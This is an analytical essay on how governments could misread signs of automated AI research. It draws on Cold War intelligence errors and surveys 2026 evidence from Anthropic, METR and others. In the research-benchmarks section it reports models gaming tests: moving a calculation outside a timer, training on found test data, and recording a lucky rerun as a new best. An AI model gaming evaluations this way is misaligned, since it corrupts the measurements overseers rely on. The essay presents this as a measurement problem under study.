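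The best-known account of the KGB's computer model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015. The model weighed about 40,000 economic, military and political factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 percent. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. Part of the passage is still secret, but the released part mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, had made any plans based on the model.

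On 17 February 1983 KGB headquarters told its stations that RYaN was now especially urgent and ordered them to set up a permanent watch with their entire operational staff, according to the CIA's *The 1983 War Scare*. Stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. A steady run of empty reports could have calmed Moscow. In London, none of the political officers working on RYaN believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the station kept sending alarming reports about Western military preparations because headquarters kept asking for them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain, later said that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it. Moscow could then take reports that its own demands had produced as confirmation of its fears.

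CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* argues that KGB officers found evidence of a coming attack because Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982, was convinced they would. East German records suggest that his views were more complicated. In July 1981 he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war".

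### Did Able Archer come close to war?

In its yearly Able Archer exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year, for the first time, messages sent beforehand moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the Soviet reaction, which included more than 36 intelligence flights and the use of helicopters to carry nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. The Soviets also stopped all other military flights for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert but decided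 not to raise American readiness to match. When he retired in 1989, he wrote a memo warning that the exercise could have ended in disaster, and the memo prompted the Board's review.

After interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the Board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger." It especially criticized American analysts who had dismissed the Soviet fear as propaganda in 1984. The Board argued that even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, the analysts should have weighed the danger of dismissing the fear if it was real.

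Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the story of a near miss, using East European records that the Board did not have. He argues that RYaN could not have set off a panic because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had not yet been made, and officials did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of a model whose reports went to the Politburo every month.

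Miles also shows that Warsaw Pact officers knew Able Archer was an exercise. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered it in barely more than a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war, and Soviet officers who monitored NATO's communications believed they would recognise a real order to release nuclear weapons. The Politburo discussed only domestic business at its next meeting. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when anyone who feared a real attack would have had reason to stay on alert. Miles adds that six weeks earlier the General Staff had readily accepted Petrov's judgement about the satellite alarm.

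Much of the case that Able Archer was a near miss comes from Gordievsky, who recalled a telegram from Moscow that nobody has found in the archives. Even the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), whose conclusion is titled "The War Scare Was for Real", relied on his published testimony for the Soviet response to the exercise.

Miles is convincing about the Soviet leadership, although most of the relevant Russian archives remain closed and many of his witnesses were former officials speaking years later. He is less convincing about the armed forces. He explains their alert as a routine response to large NATO exercises and, at some missile bases, as a precaution for a national holiday. But two senior CIA officials called the alert of the Soviet air forces "abnormally high" in a reply to Perroots that the National Security Archive republished in 2025. The Archive also published a Soviet General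 Staff article from February 1984 which said that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack.

Some Soviet commanders most probably took precautions against an attack that the Politburo did not expect. A precautionary American alert in response would have been more dangerous, and the CIA officials worried that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended one. It would have given Soviet commanders real evidence of the preparations they feared.

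### Iraq, from Osirak to the invasion

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, to stop Iraq from using it to make plutonium for a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources, found that the strike "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist".

Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction until then. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, summarising her research, notes that the reactor was poorly designed for a weapons programme and that its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had misused it. After the attack, Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, committed to increasing the programme's scientists and funding tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

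The strike did have one effect that Israel wanted, because it forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and use a slower, more difficult route to a bomb. Yet ten years later, despite a very inefficient programme, Iraq was close to being able to build one. Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes on nuclear programmes may halt them for a time, but can also drive them underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

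Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors kept visiting the sites that Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium with a method that few Western analysts were looking for, because the United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* recounts that United Nations inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War were surprised by the size of the programme and by how close it had come to a bomb.

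Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, but it did much of this in secret and without proper records, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. Western analysts remembered how much Iraq had hidden before 1991 and assumed that it was hiding weapons again. This assumption contributed to a false alarm in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

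A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had accepted information that fitted the theory that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction and discounted information that did not. The CIA, for example, believed that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts correctly thought the tubes were more likely to be for ordinary rockets.

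Inspectors returned in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles. By the rule that applied to Soviet missile bases, each empty site should have lowered the odds that Iraq had the weapons. But analysts who assume that the Iraqis always move the weapons before inspectors arrive are setting c, the chance of finding them, to zero, so no number of empty sites can change their minds. The analysts of the 1950s had some excuse for this because they could not see most of the Soviet Union, whereas those of 2002 had inspectors on the ground. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their search afterwards found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

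### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies keep much of their research secret, but outsiders can see some parts of it much better than others. Anyone can test a released model, much as the United States could watch Soviet test flights. It is harder to see how much research an unreleased model does inside the company, just as it was harder to count deployed Soviet missiles. A foreign analyst who could only test released models would be tempted to estimate how much research the unreleased one was doing from what the rival was capable of and how much it would gain, which is how the agencies arrived at their estimate of 500 missiles.

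The closest parallel is RYaN, which tried to turn a vague danger into a list of signs and a score. A government could do the same with a capability index by deciding that a certain lead over its rival's models, or a certain deficit, meant danger. The people collecting the signs would face the same pressure as the KGB's London station. An embassy that had to report signs of an intelligence explosion every two weeks would always have something to send, because AI systems write much of the code at the leading companies and new models keep appearing.

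Governments ran all the weapons programmes described here, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI systems. These companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and to play down its dangers to regulators. Khrushchev exaggerated too, and his statements helped persuade the Americans that the Soviets were racing ahead. But AI companies also publish research, sell their models abroad and hire each other's staff. Governments therefore seem less likely to face a complete surprise like that of 1949, and more likely to face a confusing excess of evidence.

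Preventive sabotage of a rival's private AI companies might also lead the rival's government to take over their work and hide it, much as Iraq hid its nuclear weapons work after the attack on Osirak. The rival would start from a much stronger position than Iraq, which had hardly any weapons programme at the time.

Photographs could settle the missile gap because everyone agreed on what a launcher was. No equivalent evidence exists for an intelligence explosion, because researchers have not agreed on what level of any indicator would show that one had begun. In the other cases, someone also knew the truth. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, and NATO's commanders knew that Able Archer was an exercise, so they could in principle have corrected the error if their rivals had been willing to believe them. An AI company might not know whether its own research loop was sustaining itself,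 so even an honest answer from its government might not settle the question.

The agencies took nearly four years to correct their missile forecasts, but the Soviet build-up was slow enough that the delay cost mainly money. Governments could have less time to correct a mistake about AI. Chan and colleagues' central estimate was that progress would be ten times faster about 17 months after AI had fully automated AI research. That estimate could be far off in either direction, so a government that received a warning would not know how long it could safely wait for better evidence.

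## Which signs of automated AI research are most easily misread?

Employees of AI companies can measure how much code AI writes, ask colleagues how much faster they work, and test models that no outsider has seen. Most of these figures rose steeply in 2026. But they mainly measure how much AI contributes to research, whereas an alarm should depend on how much faster AI improves as a result, which can be a far smaller change.

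### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude, the company's family of AI models, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI is probably the easiest indicator to misread. One viral post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", but State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explained that the figure referred to code, not engineers.

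Even people who correctly quote the share of code written by AI can infer too much from it, because AI can produce lines of code very easily. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, while AI adds 400 lines of tests and minor tools. AI now writes 80% of the code and total output is up fivefold, but research may have hardly sped up. The share also rises if AI uses more lines than a person would for the same function, or if the company puts more effort into products that need a lot of routine code.

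In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so the company did not gain four years of valuable work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

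One check would be to strip needless lines from samples of human and AI code and compare what is left. Another would be to count only the code that researchers still use some months later.

### Work with little supervision

The share of research tasks that AI does with only high-level supervision seems more informative, because it concerns research itself. It was reportedly 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

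That is a big change in five months, though people still directed about three quarters of the tasks more closely. The share done with less direction depends on what counts as a task. If researchers give agents (AI systems that work through a job on their own) many small jobs they would once have skipped, the share rises even if people direct the hard jobs as closely as before. It also rises if busy researchers stop checking the work, even if AI is no more capable than before.

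It can also be hard to tell whether a person or an AI model did the research. Anthropic described this problem in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, a human had specified the approach and the model had carried it out reliably.

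Anthropic's evidence on research judgment is also easy to misread. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. In 64% of cases, a separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The rise suggests that the models are improving, but the 64% figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than a researcher, because the sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

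A company could check the supervision figure by having the same people rate a sample of tasks from different months without knowing the dates, and by weighting each task by its importance. It could also look at how often errors were found later. Outsiders can help too, as when a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

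### What staff think of their own speed

In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams answered the company's opt-in poll about Mythos Preview. They estimated how much they produced with the model compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Their answers varied widely, and the geometric mean (an average that extreme answers affect less) was about four times as much. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

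People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown is out of date, because those programmers used models far weaker than today's. The misjudgment is still relevant, because a company that had relied only on its staff's own estimates would have recorded a productivity gain when there was a loss.

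METR has had trouble repeating the trial. Some developers kept tasks out of the later study because they expected AI to speed them up, so the study lost the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much they get done.

METR (2026) has since used an AI model to judge 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its own staff, and estimated that AI had made the work between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The researcher responsible treats this as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain was substantially lower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving every participant the same task. Participants were randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning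 a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more on that kind of task, but the study did not compare either model with working without AI.

Speed is also a poor guide to value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders in spring 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that once would have taken days, even though the project hardly needs it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

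The survey is limited because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected for it.

METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work, and asking about value rather than speed. It had earlier criticised an Anthropic survey about Opus 4.6 for its small sample, leading or imprecise framing, and coarse answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

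### Why a large uplift can yield a small acceleration

Anthropic took its staff's fourfold estimate seriously but concluded that AI was less than doubling the speed of its overall progress, and both figures could be correct.

Suppose coding fills half of a researcher's day and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other half, spent choosing what to try, interpreting results and talking to colleagues, takes as long as before. Ten hours of work now take five and a half, so the researcher gets through 1.8 times as much. If a sixth of that output has little value, useful output is only 1.5 times what it was.

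The researcher also has to test ideas on computer chips, and coding faster does not provide more chips. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, suggests a rough formula in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If everyone works X times as fast with the same number of chips, software research speeds up by a factor of X^0.55. If everyone works 1.5 times as fast, research therefore goes about 1.25 times as fast.

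Finally, Redwood Research estimates that a third of AI progress comes from training models on more chips, which faster researchers do not affect. The overall speed-up is therefore

(2/3 × X^0.55) + 1/3

which comes to 1.17. A tenfold gain in coding speed has become a 17% gain in the pace of AI progress. The time shares and the amount of low-value work are invented for this example, but each step would shrink the gain with any realistic numbers.

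Diminishing returns shrink it further over time, since researchers need an ever larger uplift just to hold the new pace.

### Redwood Research's objection

Anthropic observed an uplift of about fourfold and estimated that it would need roughly ten times that, or about 40-fold, to double the pace of its overall progress. Redwood Research doubts this estimate. By its formula, the pace would double if staff worked about 5.3 times as fast, and a true fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

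Much of the dispute is about what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research distinguishes several possibilities:

- Everyone at the company does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- The company has four times as many people. This helps much less, because people have to coordinate and duplicate each other's work.
- Staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI. This helps less again, because they chose some of that work only because AI made it easy.

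Anthropic did not say which of these it meant. Redwood Research thought the first was very unlikely and estimated the gain in that sense at about 1.55 times, which by its formula speeds up progress by only 18%. If it had believed in a real fourfold gain, it would have shortened its median forecast for an AI that can take over coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood Research finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold speed-up makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's figure of 40 implies an exponent of about 0.25, just below the range. So even if the staff are right, the same answer from them could mean a modest acceleration or a doubling of the pace of progress.

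Redwood Research has the stronger argument about method, because a number without a definition can't support a precise conclusion. But it agreed with Anthropic that progress in April was probably less than twice as fast as before.

The uplift from AI can also be estimated by working backwards from the rate of progress. METR assessed Anthropic's models in the autumn and found that they were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the uplift this would require. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that software research would have to go two to three times as fast, since software is only one source of progress. If labour and computing power matter equally, researchers' speed must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to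 about ten times because several months of faster progress will have used up easy ideas. Anthropic's staff were by then informally reporting an uplift of about twelve times.

The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because Cotra says the true requirement could be substantially higher or lower. It does show that a company could report being "twelve times as productive" when its rate of progress has only doubled. A minister who mistook the productivity figure for the rate of progress would think the company was making a year's progress every month.

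### Research benchmarks

Companies also test models on sample research tasks. Anthropic long used its tasks to rule out danger, since a model that failed them probably could not speed up research much. But a model that passes them may still be unable to do so. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had passed nearly all of them, and Anthropic stopped treating the results as evidence either way.

In one task, an AI model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The improvement is striking, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score. Companies can train models on many such tasks, so scores may rise much faster than the ability to do research that can't be scored automatically.

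Scores can also rise when the model has not improved. In a test of writing fast code for AI chips, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and run code, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Models also raise their scores by cheating. Mythos Preview moved the main calculation in one test to a place where the timer did not count it, and in another it found the test data and trained on them. Anthropic threw out the affected runs. During ordinary work, Mythos Preview once ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

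Human review is a stronger check than an automatic score. In March 2026 METR published a test of this using SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs in open-source software and automated tests check the results. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR found that they would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of a set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and METR corrected for this strictness. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The result is therefore weak evidence about how good current models are, but it shows that benchmark scores can be much higher than the share of work that is usable.

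More recent models still do worse when people judge their work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

METR found a similar gap when it updated its tests in November. In one new task, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers could use. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Someone who saw only the first half of that judgment might well raise an alarm.

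### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later. The longest horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before.

A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and most tasks in the test are self-contained software problems. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for 12 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. In early 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours at a 50% success rate but only an hour and ten minutes at 80%.

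The estimates are least reliable for the newest models, the ones that matter for a warning. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than twelve times the bottom, or over three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The measurement therefore could not show whether the model was on trend or well ahead of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the test has few very long tasks, and that METR had to guess how long a person would take on many of them. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, little also remains to show where its limit lies.

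The time-horizon scale can make a small improvement look like a burst of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although that is also a tenfold increase.

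The long-run trend is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a warning of a sudden acceleration has to be based on the last few models, because there is no time to wait for a long trend. Adding more long tasks and timing more people on them would help. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

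### When the indicators understate the change

People can also discount these indicators too much. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, but later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

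Tests can hide progress when a model nears the limit of what they can measure. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which was near that limit, and a far more capable model might have received the same result. Public data can also hide progress because it leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once those are counted.

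Surveys and trials can also understate how much AI helps. Asking people how much longer the same work would take without AI leaves out valuable projects they could not otherwise have attempted. Trials underestimate AI's usefulness when the tasks it helps with most drop out of the sample.

Companies may also describe a borderline result cautiously. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company has promised extra precautions once the speedup reaches that factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)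 considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to two.

### Combining indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single metric tracks the automation of AI research perfectly. It proposes 14 and recommends using them together, so that each makes up for the weaknesses of others. Besides benchmarks and staff surveys, it suggests recording how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of labour. Companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

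Adding more metrics helps only if they fail for different reasons. The two-sensor rule for missile warnings works because satellites and radars give false alarms for different reasons. The share of code written by AI, the lines each engineer merges and the staff's own estimates all go up when people use coding agents more, whether or not research speeds up, so a rise in all three is closer to one piece of evidence than three. A rise in staff estimates would be stronger evidence if a randomised experiment also found a large gain, and if researchers' time records showed that they now spent their days on work AI could not do.

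| Indicator | What can raise it without faster AI progress | What can hide a real acceleration | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Longer code, minor tools, more routine product work | Little room left to rise once AI writes nearly everything | Strip needless lines, and count code still in use months later |
| Share of research tasks with only high-level supervision | Easier tasks, looser definitions, less careful checking | Key tasks that AI has taken over count no more than trivial ones | Blind ratings of tasks from different months, weighted by importance |
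| Staff estimates of uplift | Enthusiastic respondents, confusing speed with value | Staff who correct too much for past overestimates, new kinds of work left out | Randomised trials on fixed tasks, and managers' estimates of value |
| Research benchmarks | Training on similar tasks, better scaffolds, cheating | Scores near the maximum | Expert review of the finished work |
| Time horizons | Chance results on a few long tasks, errors in human times | Too few tasks that are hard enough | More long tasks with measured human times, and several models in a row above trend |

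## Did the jump in AI progress in 2026 signal an intelligence explosion?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published test results in which Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. By one calculation, Anthropic's rate of progress had more than quadrupled. The company credited its human researchers rather than AI, and the next model it announced was back on the old trend. The jump therefore seemed to be a false alarm about an intelligence explosion. But seven months later METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

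### One model above the line

Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores don't match the public ones. Anthropic renamed its version a day after publication to avoid confusion with the original, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026).

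*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the results, uses scores read off Anthropic's graph. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in early February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the old pace, that eight-point gain would have taken roughly six months.

The analysis then projected that speed forward. Time horizons would double every month, and by the end of 2026 AI systems could complete tasks that take a person more than five years. By mid-2027 they could complete tasks that would take a person 300 years. The author thought this unlikely and warned readers not to put much confidence in the forecast, and the whole calculation depended on a single model. Even so, the forecast could have badly frightened a government that heard it without the warning.

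Even that model's score was uncertain. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card, points out that the score had large error bars and that most benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview.

### Where to break the trend

An analyst calculates a speed-up from such a graph by fitting one straight line to the older models and a steeper one to the newer models, then dividing the second slope by the first. The result depends on the breakpoint, where the first line ends and the second begins. Anthropic tried more than one. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

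A simplified version of the calculation shows why the two figures are so far apart. Suppose the newest model is d points above the old line, the old pace is s points a year, and the break came t years before the model. A straight line from the break to the new model then gives

speed-up = 1 + d / (s × t)

The extra points are the same in either case, but a later break means they arrived in less time. On the rough readings above, Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points above the old line. A break two months before Mythos Preview gives a speed-up of 3.1, one at Opus 4.5 gives 1.9, and one a full year before Mythos Preview gives 1.3. Anthropic's higher figure of 4.28 doesn't quite fit these readings, which were taken by eye from a graph. The analysis notes this mismatch too, but the pattern is the same.

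As t approaches zero, the speed-up grows without limit. An analyst can therefore make any model that beats the trend look like an explosion by putting the break just before its release, or make a real change look mild by putting the break early. In April, analysts had no good way to choose between the two dates, because there were hardly any newer models to show which line progress was following.

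### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

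Outsiders had some reason to be cautious about this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which covered the older Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But METR found the company's evidence inadequate to establish that, and said the company had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

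However, the timing supports Anthropic's explanation. Mythos Preview could not have helped with research that was finished before it existed, so any help must have come mostly from weaker models. In February, Anthropic's researchers had estimated that Opus 4.6 roughly doubled productivity. Even if that was right, it would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast by Redwood Research's formula, well short of 1.86.

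### Other explanations for the jump

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also doubted that AI assistance could explain the jump. He thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large increase in computing power. One model has little effect on a trend. Anthropic's models had also been behind the leaders on the public index, so the company may simply have caught up.

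Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. A leak also described a new class of models above Opus. A company can't make its models five times larger every few months, so a jump like this brings future progress forward without changing the long-run pace. But the evidence for this explanation was also weak. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that training had taken about 10^27 calculations, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict.

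Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to public ones. One analyst converted the company's scores to the public scale and found Mythos Preview roughly on trend, which would mean there was no jump. But the analyst had reportedly used Claude for the conversion, and at least one of the converted scores didn't match the public figure. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index gave more weight to coding and to long autonomous tasks. He thought those skills mattered more for a feedback loop, so he would have watched Anthropic's index more closely than the public one.

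Todd could not rule out a less reassuring possibility, that AI had begun to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length. If so, progress on long tasks would keep speeding up even if AI contributed little to AI research.

If the jump was a fluke or came from a one-off increase in model size, progress should return to its old pace. If AI was learning general skills or speeding up research, later models should keep beating the old trend. A graph that ended with Mythos Preview would look the same under any of these explanations.

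### Opus 4.7 and the old trend

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, whose score fell on the old trend line. That score was only weak evidence that progress had not accelerated.

Opus 4.7 probably belonged to a smaller class of models than Mythos Preview, and a smaller model can score lower even while a company's research is speeding up. Opus 4.7 also came too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from anything that model had contributed to research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests this timing as the likely reason Opus 4.7 did not rise above the trend, though Anthropic had probably used Mythos Preview internally for some time before announcing it.

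Opus 4.7 did count against the most alarming forecast. If every new Anthropic model had been improving at more than four times the old rate, Opus 4.7 should also have been above the line.

### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress had sped up before without an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI analysed the 17 models that had set a new record on its public index, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for a change in trend and kept the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. That ratio is almost exactly the lower of Anthropic's two figures for 2026.

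Even with over a year and a half of later data, Epoch AI's result was imprecise. Its 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines fitted the data better than a single line in 80% to 90% of its repeated samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

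The cause is uncertain as well. Epoch AI says the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But OpenAI's o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, came out on 12 September 2024, after the end of the interval for the break. Reasoning models may have kept the faster trend going without starting it. METR's time-horizon data fit the reasoning-model explanation better, since they show a 40% acceleration from October 2024.

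AI-run research can hardly have caused the 2024 acceleration, because the models of early 2024 could reliably complete only tasks that take a person a few minutes. An acceleration of about 1.9 times therefore doesn't prove that a feedback loop has started. It also doesn't prove that the speedup is temporary, since the faster pace of 2024 lasted and became the baseline for judging the next change.

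In a separate analysis that also included other measures, Epoch AI again found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

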